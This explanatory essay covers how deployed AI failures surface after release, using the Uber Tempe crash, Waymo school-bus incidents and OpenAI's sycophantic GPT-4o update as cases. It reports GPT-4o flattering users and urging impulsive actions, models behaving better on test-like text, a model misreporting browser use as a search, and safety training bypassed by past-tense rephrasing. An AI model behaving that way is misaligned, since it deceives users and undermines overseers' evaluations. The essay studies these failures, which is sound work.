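# How deployed AI systems reveal failures, and who should investigate them

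## Why some failures appear only after release

An AI system is deployed once people put it to real use, whether they are customers or staff at the company that built it. Before then, the developer tests it, mostly with evaluations, which are fixed sets of tasks or questions that produce a score. Evaluations catch many faults, but several well-documented failures came to light only when users complained, a measurement changed or somebody died.

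Designed behaviour is what the developer intended the system to do, as set out in its specifications, training goals and tests. Observed behaviour is what the system does in use, as users, staff and measurements record it. The failures discussed here are unwelcome differences between the two that nobody noticed before release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risks, calls the difference between test results and real-world performance an "evaluation gap". It attributes this gap partly to the fact that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict real-world behaviour, and that no set of tests can cover every way a system will fail.

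### What produces an answer

In a language model system such as a chatbot, at least six layers produce the answer, though people refer to them together as "the model." A fault in any layer can look much the same to the person reading the answer.

A deployed system is built on its trained weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training. Given the text so far, the weights determine a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In token sampling, software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same question can get a good answer one day and a bad one the next, even if nothing in the system has changed. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calculates that an agent (a model that acts through tools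 over many steps) with a 75% success rate per attempt will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

A deployed model runs on serving hardware, which consists of large numbers of specialised processors in data centres. A faulty processor can turn a sound model's output into gibberish, as Chen, Yan and colleagues note in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025). The developer places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation, and software called the harness manages the model's memory, tools and instructions. Finally, the user's wording, pasted documents and patience all affect the output.

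Vardhan (2026), in *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures*, an opinion piece for the IEEE Computer Society, adds the data pipelines and the routing software that sends each request to one version of a model or another. He holds that most failures in use begin in these surroundings and not in the model, but he gives no counts. Chen and colleagues do. They sorted severe incidents in Microsoft's generative AI cloud services, from June 2020 to February 2024, by root cause:

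| Root cause | Share of severe incidents |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure (hardware, network, storage) | 27.2% |
| Configuration | 24.5% |
| Code bugs | 21.5% |
| Incorrect use by customers | 14.1% |
| Operators' errors | 12.7% |

The figures are consistent with Vardhan's account but don't confirm it. The scheme has no category for a flaw in the trained weights, and a database that engineers use to log service faults is probably a poor source of evidence about recurring problems in a model's behavior.

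### Rare events

Some failures escape testing because they are rare. A translation service might, for example, turn one surname in a million into an insult. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an evaluation set typically holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

Suppose that a failure occurs once in a million responses, each response being independent of the others. The probability that 10,000 test responses contain no instance of it is

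(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.99.

If a failure occurs on average once in a million responses, a developer who tests 10,000 responses before release has about a 99% chance of never seeing it. In a billion responses after release, it would be expected to occur about 1,000 times. To have a 95% chance of the failure occurring at least once in testing, the developer would need roughly three million test responses, and a person or an automated check would still have to recognise it among them.

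Larger tests help up to a point. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) how it replays recent conversations with a new model before launch. It does not expect this method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. It also says that a run of a million conversations is unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in ten million. By the formula above, the chance is about one in ten.

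A single failure rate also hides how much queries differ. Jones and colleagues give each query its own probability, p, of drawing out the unwanted behaviour. The probability of at least one failure in n queries is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

and a handful of queries with high values of p can account for most of it. This offers a way round the problem of scale. The researchers estimate p for each query in a small test, look at how the highest values grow as the number of queries rises, and extend that curve to the size of a real deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst query among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse fell within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough for a warning, though hardly for a guarantee.

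Both the simple calculation and the forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same mix as the real ones. Suppose instead that the one-in-a-million failure occurs only in very long conversations, which make up a thousandth of all use, and that it affects one in every thousand of them. A test set without long conversations will never reveal the failure, however large the set is. A set of 10,000 long conversations will reveal it about ten times, and the chance of missing it altogether is below one in 20,000. Deliberately testing a suspected weak spot more heavily than real use would is therefore often the most efficient way to find a failure, provided that somebody suspects the right spot.

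### Unrealistic tests, combined changes and poor measures

Some failures appear only after release because often nobody has tested the system on the kinds of input users send. A tax assistant might pass every test on neatly typed questions but fail on customers' blurred receipts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which rephrasing a harmful request, for instance in the past tense, got past a model's safety training.

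Models can also respond differently to material that looks like a test. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real or as evaluations, the model labelled 5.4% of real traffic and almost 100% of the material in traditional test sets as evaluations. If a model behaves better when the text resembles a test, its score is a poor guide to how it will behave after release.

Replaying real conversations removes much of this problem, but real inputs are not enough. OpenAI's forecasts of how often GPT-5-series models would misbehave were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns against 35.2 in real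 use, about 21 times too low. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated software around the model and the software used in deployment.

Some failures exist only across many exchanges. *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution* (Skumanich and Kim, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which a writing assistant's output looks fine to each team in an organisation but repeats nearly the same narrative structure across all of them. A test that grades one answer at a time could not detect this pattern.

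Failures can also get past testing when changes that are harmless on their own cause problems in combination. For example, one team might shorten the time limit for each answer while another lengthens the system prompt. Each change passes its tests, but together they cut long answers off halfway. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten pending changes make 45 pairs and more than a thousand combinations in all. Chen and colleagues found in Microsoft's records that configuration updates, which can make one component incompatible with another, caused 6.4% of the severe incidents, and bugs that spanned several components caused a further 6.3%.

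Finally, the score may be a poor measure of what matters, as when a help desk's bot earns high marks for short chats because customers give up. Even specialists often make such mistakes, which can make a system look better or worse than it is. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a published benchmark. A researcher then found several faults in the grading, including that it rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". With the grading fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Anthropic also reports that METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found tasks in its own benchmark where models were instructed to reach a certain score but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

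A poor measure does more damage when the developer also trains on it. A reward signal is a score used in training to make some kinds of output more likely. If the reward signal and the evaluation favour the same wrong thing, training will push the model towards the fault and the evaluation will record an improvement.

### How word of a failure reaches the developer

Evidence of failures after release comes from several sources, and each is incomplete. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are quick to collect, but Anthropic describes such feedback as sparse and self-selected, and users seldom explain what went wrong. A rating also records how the user felt at that moment, so a wrong answer can get a thumbs-up if the user liked it.

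Bug reports are slower but more useful, because they include a real example and raise problems that nobody had thought to test for. However, they lean towards severe faults and don't show how common a fault is. Public complaints, on social media or in the press, don't show this either, since a hundred angry posts may reflect a hundred cases or one widely shared screenshot. But they can reveal problems that bug reports miss. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that developers may have no means of detecting harms with diffuse effects, and depend entirely on reports from the people affected, some of whom may never have used the system.

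Staff who use the product in their own work can describe a fault precisely and can often look up what happened inside the system. But there are few of them, they use the product differently from the public, and they may be running a different version.

Developers can also compare versions with an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version while the others keep the old one. A difference between the groups is then probably due to the change. These tests measure what users actually do, but they take days or weeks, give little indication of why a difference arose, and reveal harm only if it affects the quantities someone chose to record. In a canary release, developers first apply a change to a small share of traffic, so that they can find faults and return to the earlier version (a rollback) before everyone is affected. Rare failures are still easy to overlook, because a canary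 release that covers ten million responses should contain only about ten cases of a one-in-a-million failure.

Automatic measurements cover all traffic continuously. They detect crashes, delays and error codes well, but are much worse at detecting fluent wrong answers, because server logs record a prompt response as a success even when it is nonsense. Averages also hide faults. Suppose a fault cuts the success rate from 90% to 50% in one slice of the traffic (a part defined by a single property, such as server type or conversation length). If that slice is 1% of all traffic, the overall rate falls only from 90% to 89.6%. Alarms sensitive enough to catch this drop would also produce many false positives.

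Chen and colleagues found that engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, while automatic monitors detected the rest. In the company's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. Part of the difference is due to immaturity, since 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview. The data end in early 2024, so the gap may well have narrowed since. But it is also hard to write an alarm that detects a bad answer, and that problem seems likely to last longer.

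### Incidents and their causes

An incident is an event in which a system's behaviour caused harm or broke the limits set for it. A near miss is an event that could have done so. Definitions of an incident vary. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, counts only harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near harm. They also note that mature high-risk fields collect near misses systematically, and that AI has no widely adopted system for doing this.

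Root-cause analysis means tracing an incident from its symptoms back to the conditions that produced it. Investigators establish what happened and when, list the conditions that could explain it, and test each one, for example by reproducing the fault or undoing a change to see whether the fault goes away. They usually publish or circulate a postmortem, a written account of the incident, its causes and the changes made afterwards.

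Early symptoms are a poor guide to a failure's cause. Chen and colleagues found that an unexpected output could come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a defect in the code or misuse. A successful repair doesn't identify the cause either, so a team that stops investigating once the service recovers may never find it. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6% by changing code, because a rollback or an improvised fix restored service sooner.

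Failures rarely have a single cause. The standard statement of this view is *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short essay by the physician Richard Cook (1998), written with hospitals, transport and power generation in mind. Cook argues that complex systems always contain flaws but keep running because layers of defence absorb them. In his account, a catastrophe requires several small failures to combine, each necessary but none sufficient alone. He also warns that change introduces new forms of failure, which are hard to see in advance because people focus on the expected benefits.

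The truncated answers described earlier had four contributing causes, meaning conditions without which an incident would not have happened or would have been milder. The fault required both the shorter time limit and the longer system prompt. Nobody caught it sooner because the test procedure tried each change alone and the monitor counted half an answer as a success. An investigator who names only the time limit is correct but leaves the other three causes in place.

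Cook goes further and says that attributing an accident to a "root cause" is fundamentally wrong and comes from the need to assign blame. That seems too strong for everyday faults. Chen and colleagues reproduce an alert that pointed to an expired access key, and for most purposes the expired key is the cause. Cook's argument is stronger when investigators ask why nobody renewed the key, and strongest for serious incidents, where several defences must have failed. Investigators still use the term "root-cause analysis", often for work that ends in a list of contributing causes.

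Cook also warns about hindsight. Once the outcome is known, the signs that led up to it look far more obvious than they did to the people on duty, so it is easy to conclude that a competent person would have noticed them. A fair investigation has to reconstruct what those people could see at the time, including the signals that came to nothing.

This affects who should investigate. Many organisations rely on a single operator to watch a system or diagnose its failure alone. The alternative is an investigation team, in which several people with different knowledge and access establish the causes together. A team costs more and can blur responsibility, but a single operator may lack the access or expertise needed to investigate some of the layers. Published investigations may show whether failures of deployed AI systems require teams or whether one well-placed owner would do as well.

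## The Uber test-car death of 2018 and its federal investigation

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Hers is the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car. A lone operator sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over if the software made a mistake. The case bears on whether one person can supervise such a system and on what it takes to find out why one failed.

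The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, sent a team. Twenty months later it adopted its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The investigators had detailed evidence because the car had recorded what its sensors detected, how its software classified each object and where the operator was looking.

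### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own driving system. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, travelling at about 44 mph. The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It then classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted where the object would go. From the system's logs, the NTSB reconstructed this sequence:

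| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and moving along the left lane |
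| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane; emergency, and a one-second suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator begins to steer, at 39 mph |

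Herzberg was walking across the road towards the car's lane the whole time, but the software failed to predict this because it discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed its classification of her. It based each prediction on an object's earlier positions, known as its tracking history, and on a typical goal for objects of that class. A single position gives no speed or direction, so without the history the software had little more than the assumed goal to go on. It assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, and it treated them as stationary. Until the last second and a half, it therefore always predicted that she would either stay still or travel parallel to the car.

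Classifying Herzberg as a pedestrian would have helped only to a limited extent, because the software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing a road only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a person's movements, but only if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Although the software made almost no provision for jaywalkers, Uber used motorised dummies to train its operators to expect them, and operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely.

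By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the pedestrian required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. The company had capped both the car's deceleration, at 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), and how quickly that deceleration could increase. In such an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second to give itself time to check that the hazard was real, or the operator time to take over. Uber had introduced this pause because false detections might otherwise make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. No alarm sounded when the pause began. Uber had designed the software to brake as hard as its limits allowed after the pause only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, as happened here, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gently, even if harder braking would make the impact less severe.

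Removing the pause alone might not have saved Herzberg. The logged speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from her when the pause began. By a rough calculation, if the car had braked at once within Uber's two limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because the deceleration had to build up gradually. The software lost more time in the preceding four seconds, when it had detected her but made no plan to slow down.

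Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two companies said this was because both sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for deciding between conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. In 17, the car avoided her by slowing enough for her to move out of the way, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in a good result. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, drove the same model at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

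The driving system logged no sensor or system failure during the trip. The discarded history, the pause and the disabled brakes were all part of its design, and each had some technical rationale. Together they left the car with almost no protection except the operator.

### Watching a mostly reliable machine

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that this allowed it to run more cars. The operator in the Tempe crash had started her training in the recording role and switched to working alone that October.

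Records from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on the operator's phone for the whole trip. In-car video showed her looking down towards the console, where she had put the phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet, but its log recorded no interaction.

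An attentive driver would probably have avoided the collision. Herzberg appears in the dashboard video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who went to the road at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than the recording suggests. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. Full braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the previous bend would have stopped the car in time. This is a point in favour of using a single operator, since one person doing the job as instructed would probably have been enough.

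Whether Uber could reasonably expect one person to keep monitoring the automation is a separate question. Research across several industries finds that people monitor automation poorly and are worse at detecting its failures when those failures are rare, a problem usually called automation complacency. An operator whose machine fails once a month, rather than every ten minutes, gets no regular practice or reminders to watch, and each uneventful look away makes the next one seem safer. The Tempe operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the lap before the crash, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same section of road without incident.

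This can cancel out the benefit of better software. Suppose a system makes 100 dangerous mistakes in some period and its operator catches 95, so five get through. If the developer then cuts the mistakes to 10, but the operator, who now sees very few, catches only half, five still get through.

Uber had ways to counter the problem but made little use of them. A camera faced the operator, but managers checked the recordings infrequently, usually only after someone had reported a violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 the company identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. So it had evidence before the crash that the problem went beyond one careless employee. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the recordings of the Tempe operator, who had received a performance award for the last quarter of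 2017.

The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection when it took the second person out of its test cars. This seems right, if only because few drivers would watch television with a colleague in the next seat. But the second person's main task had been to take notes, and the agency gave no comparison of safety records for cars with one and two operators, so the size of the benefit is unknown. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and added a camera system that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

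### The probable cause and the criminal case

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It also listed contributing causes, including Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency. The agency attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division or formal safety plan, and it had given a safety manager's duties to a head of operations with no experience in safety management.

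The remaining contributing causes were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight of testing by Arizona's transport department. The state did not require companies that tested with a person in the car to apply for permission or submit a safety plan.

This ranking of causes is open to question. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, but so would the automatic braking that Uber had disabled, according to a simulation by Volvo, and a version of Uber's software from six months later, according to a simulation by Uber. When any of several changes would have been enough, choosing one as "the" probable cause is partly a convention. *Safety in the Skies*, a review of the NTSB's aviation work by the research organisation RAND, recommended that the agency adopt a broader statement of causation. The Tempe statement illustrates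 the problem, because its first sentence mentions the operator's phone but not Uber.

The NTSB's six recommendations show more clearly what the investigators thought needed to change. All six concern how organisations plan, approve or manage tests. Two went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle officials and one to Uber.

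Prosecutors decided in March 2019 that they had no basis for holding Uber criminally liable as a company. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

This outcome is compatible with the NTSB's findings. Airways, an aviation magazine, points out that parallel inquiries into one event address different questions under different rules. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant committed a particular crime, and a missing safety plan may contribute to a death without being a crime. But a company that learned only from the criminal case might dismiss the operator, repeat the rule about phones and leave the emergency brakes switched off.

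### How the NTSB investigates

Federal regulations describe the agency's investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no formal issues and no adverse parties". The agency does not assign blame or legal liability, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. These rules should make companies and witnesses more willing to cooperate. They cannot guarantee an accurate account, as the Tempe operator's statement about the tablet shows.

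An investigator in charge directs the work, and NTSB specialists each lead a group in one area of expertise. In Tempe the specialists covered the road, the vehicle, the company's operations, human performance and the onboard recorders. Ensar Becic chaired a separate group that examined the driving software and produced its own *Vehicle Automation Report*.

The agency has only about 400 employees and relies on outsiders for much of its technical knowledge. In *The Party System*, the NTSB explains that it designates other organisations as parties to an investigation if they can contribute expertise. These often include the companies whose products or staff were involved, since they can supply the facts fastest. In Tempe the parties were Volvo, Uber and Arizona's transport department, and the NTSB criticised two of them in its final report.

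Several rules limit the parties' influence. Parties join only the fact-finding phase, and the NTSB calls participation a privilege that confers no rights. Its 2024 guidance also excludes the parties' lawyers and press staff from the progress meetings investigators hold each evening at an accident scene.

The Tempe investigation drew on an unusually wide range of evidence. Uber supplied the driving system's logs and a replay of the sensor data, and Volvo ran simulations. The local police measured the road's grip and obtained the streaming records, while a federal aviation laboratory tested Herzberg's blood. Some findings depended on combining these sources. For instance, the claim about the tablet was hard to believe once investigators had compared it with the tablet's log, the streaming records and the video of the operator's eyes.

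The NTSB cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations. In December 2019 it asked NHTSA to respond within 90 days to those from its Tempe investigation, and NHTSA replied the following March. Transport companies typically adopt the NTSB's recommendations, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). This record is one reason some people want a similar body for AI companies.

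### What the method costs

The most obvious drawback of the investigation is how long it took. Uber was testing on public roads again eleven months before the final report. The delay did less harm than it might have, because investigators told Uber about safety problems as they found them. By December 2018 the company had ended the one-second pause, kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on and changed its software to retain an object's tracking history. Pennsylvania also acted before the report, issuing guidance for test cars in July 2018. Its officials said the crash had significantly influenced the guidance. Arizona had made no such change by the time of the report, so other developers could still test there as Uber had.

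A second drawback is that investigators depend on the companies they are investigating. The NTSB could compare Uber's data on the car's speed and movement with Volvo's own recorders, and found them consistent. But those recorders covered only 8 to 15 seconds and did not show how Uber's software had classified Herzberg. The investigators had to rely on Uber for the sequence in the table above. There is no sign that the company altered or withheld anything, but an omission would have been hard to detect. The claim that Uber's revised software would have avoided the crash also rests on the company's own simulation.

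The party system makes this problem harder to avoid, because the organisations that know most about an accident often have the most to lose from the findings. RAND's review recommended strengthening the system. Excluding the companies would remove the conflict of interest, but investigators would lose the engineers best able to explain the logs.

### Driverless cars and school buses

In January 2026 the NTSB opened an investigation into Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, whose cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Most of the evidence came from cameras on the buses. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the Austin school district had documented 23 such incidents, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. Waymo said that none of the Austin incidents had involved a collision and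 that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

Waymo had already updated its software to correct the fault by 17 November 2025, and it announced a voluntary recall the following month. But its cars had committed at least four more violations in Austin by late January, according to the CBS News report *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

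A later incident shows how human error can still lead a driverless car to fail. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

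The operator in Tempe had to monitor a long stretch of uneventful driving, while the assistant had to answer a specific question about a car that had already stopped. Calling on a person only when the software is unsure may reduce complacency, but here one wrong answer undid a correct decision by the software. Preliminary findings do not establish causes, so it remains open whether the assistant had a poor view, too little time or inadequate training. Whatever the cause, an update to the car's software would not necessarily prevent errors by the people who advise it.

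The agency is also examining a collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, in which a Waymo car struck a child near her school and caused minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Investigators have footage from a school surveillance camera as well as from the car, so they don't depend entirely on the company for the sequence of events, but the comparison with a human driver is harder to check independently.

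Both NTSB investigations were still open in March 2026. The agency expected the Austin inquiry to take 12 to 14 months, which would put its final report in early 2027. NHTSA, which has enforcement powers that the NTSB lacks, has been looking into whether Waymo's correction worked. In November 2026 it opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

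*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny, quotes a filing in which the regulator said that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified occurred after 17 November 2025. Waymo says that it has received no citations since March. The update may still have helped, since Waymo's cars may have met many more school buses after that date than before. To judge the update, investigators would need the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus, and they would probably have to ask Waymo for the number of encounters.

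## The GPT-4o update that flattered users

Uber had recordings that might have warned it about its operators, but its managers rarely looked at them. OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 despite a warning from its own testers, who felt that something was off about it.

The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. More seriously, OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

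OpenAI published two accounts of the problem. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared late on 29 April according to VentureBeat (2025), attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with far more detail about training, testing and the decision to launch.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm quickly because it required no retraining. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

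### How a new reward signal can favour flattery

People outside the company could investigate only part of this. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's hidden system prompt before and after the rollback, and compared the two versions for changes that might explain the flattery. But the causes OpenAI named the next day were mainly in training, which outsiders could not examine.

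OpenAI refines its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which it rates a model's responses with several reward signals and trains the model on the ratings. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The relative weight of each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

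The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and, among other changes, altered how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the model's shift toward sycophancy when combined. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift.

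An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan and the model writes two answers. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while the flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are

candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

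The candid answer scores higher when w is below 0.375. Now suppose another team adds a signal for how well an answer uses ChatGPT's memory of the user, and this signal gives the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.8.

| Weights | Candid | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| Primary 75%, thumbs 25% | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| Primary 75%, memory 25% | 0.725 | 0.575 |
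| Primary 50%, thumbs 25%, memory 25% | 0.625 | 0.675 |

Each signal passes when the developer tests it alone. When the two are combined, the flattering answer scores slightly higher, and every further round of training makes answers like it more common. A habit learned this way can also spread to settings where nobody rewarded it.

User approval is a misleading reward because people like flattery even when it does them no good. The best evidence is an experiment with 2,405 people by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford, published in *Science* in March 2026. Lee (2026) summarises it in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean essay on AI flattery. After one conversation with a flattering model, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make up. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again, and a thumbs-up from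 such a user would count in training as a success.

The thumbs signal is a plausible cause of the flattery and fits the symptoms, but the public evidence doesn't establish how much it or the other changes mattered. Lambert (2025), a researcher who writes about model training, infers in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI had trained a separate model to predict users' ratings, and that this model proved too easy to exploit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite than OpenAI and write that its teams "discovered the culprit", too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. But neither of OpenAI's accounts describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery disappeared, which would have been the most direct test.

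### What the checks showed

OpenAI had put the update through several kinds of check:

| Check | Result | Ability to reveal flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including those of behaviour | Not broad or deep enough |
| Safety evaluations | Among the best of the candidate versions | Focused mostly on malicious users, with some tests on topics such as suicide |
| A/B tests | Users liked the new version | Counted approval, which flattery can raise |
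| Hands-on expert testing | Some testers felt the behaviour was "slightly" off | Could notice flattery but produced no score |

OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy, although it had written in its Model Spec that the model should avoid it. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted. A sycophancy test was feasible, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

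Their account of the A/B tests also goes further than OpenAI's. Four employees told them that users preferred the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The return rate had become an important measure for the product team.

The two accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had said HH felt off. According to the newspaper, HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, and three employees said the team had created a Slack channel about the problem. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed sycophancy but never recorded it as a formal test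 finding. The employees were speaking with hindsight, and OpenAI had an interest in describing the warning as vague. The difference matters because a manager can do little with "slightly off" but could act on "too much validation", which is the fault users complained about within days.

### The decision to launch

The update had good scores, but some testers had doubts about it. OpenAI launched it and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

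The decision to release the update was easier to defend at the time than it looks now. A company would release very little if it cancelled every release that made somebody uneasy. Lambert points out that models often seem odd, that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one, and that OpenAI probably had hundreds of measurements to weigh against the testers' impressions.

However, the many good results were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had trained the model on thumbs-up ratings and then used thumbs-up ratings, among other measures, to judge it in the A/B tests, so it would probably have done well in them whether it had become more useful or just more flattering. The offline evaluations did not share this bias, but they weren't designed to catch flattery. Only the expert testers were likely to notice the difference, so OpenAI had reason to investigate further when they disagreed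 with the A/B results. It could, for instance, have given the old and new versions a few hundred bad plans and counted how often each praised them.

The testers also had no power to stop the release. A failed safety evaluation could block a launch, but a concern about the model's personality was only one factor in the decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who discussed the second account on his blog, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. This complicates the case for teams. People with different expertise looked at the update and some of them noticed a problem, but a single owner with a veto and good judgment about tone might have prevented the incident. Finding its cause took more people, and on the Monday several teams met in an improvised war room to go through the components of HH.

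### Was it fixed within days?

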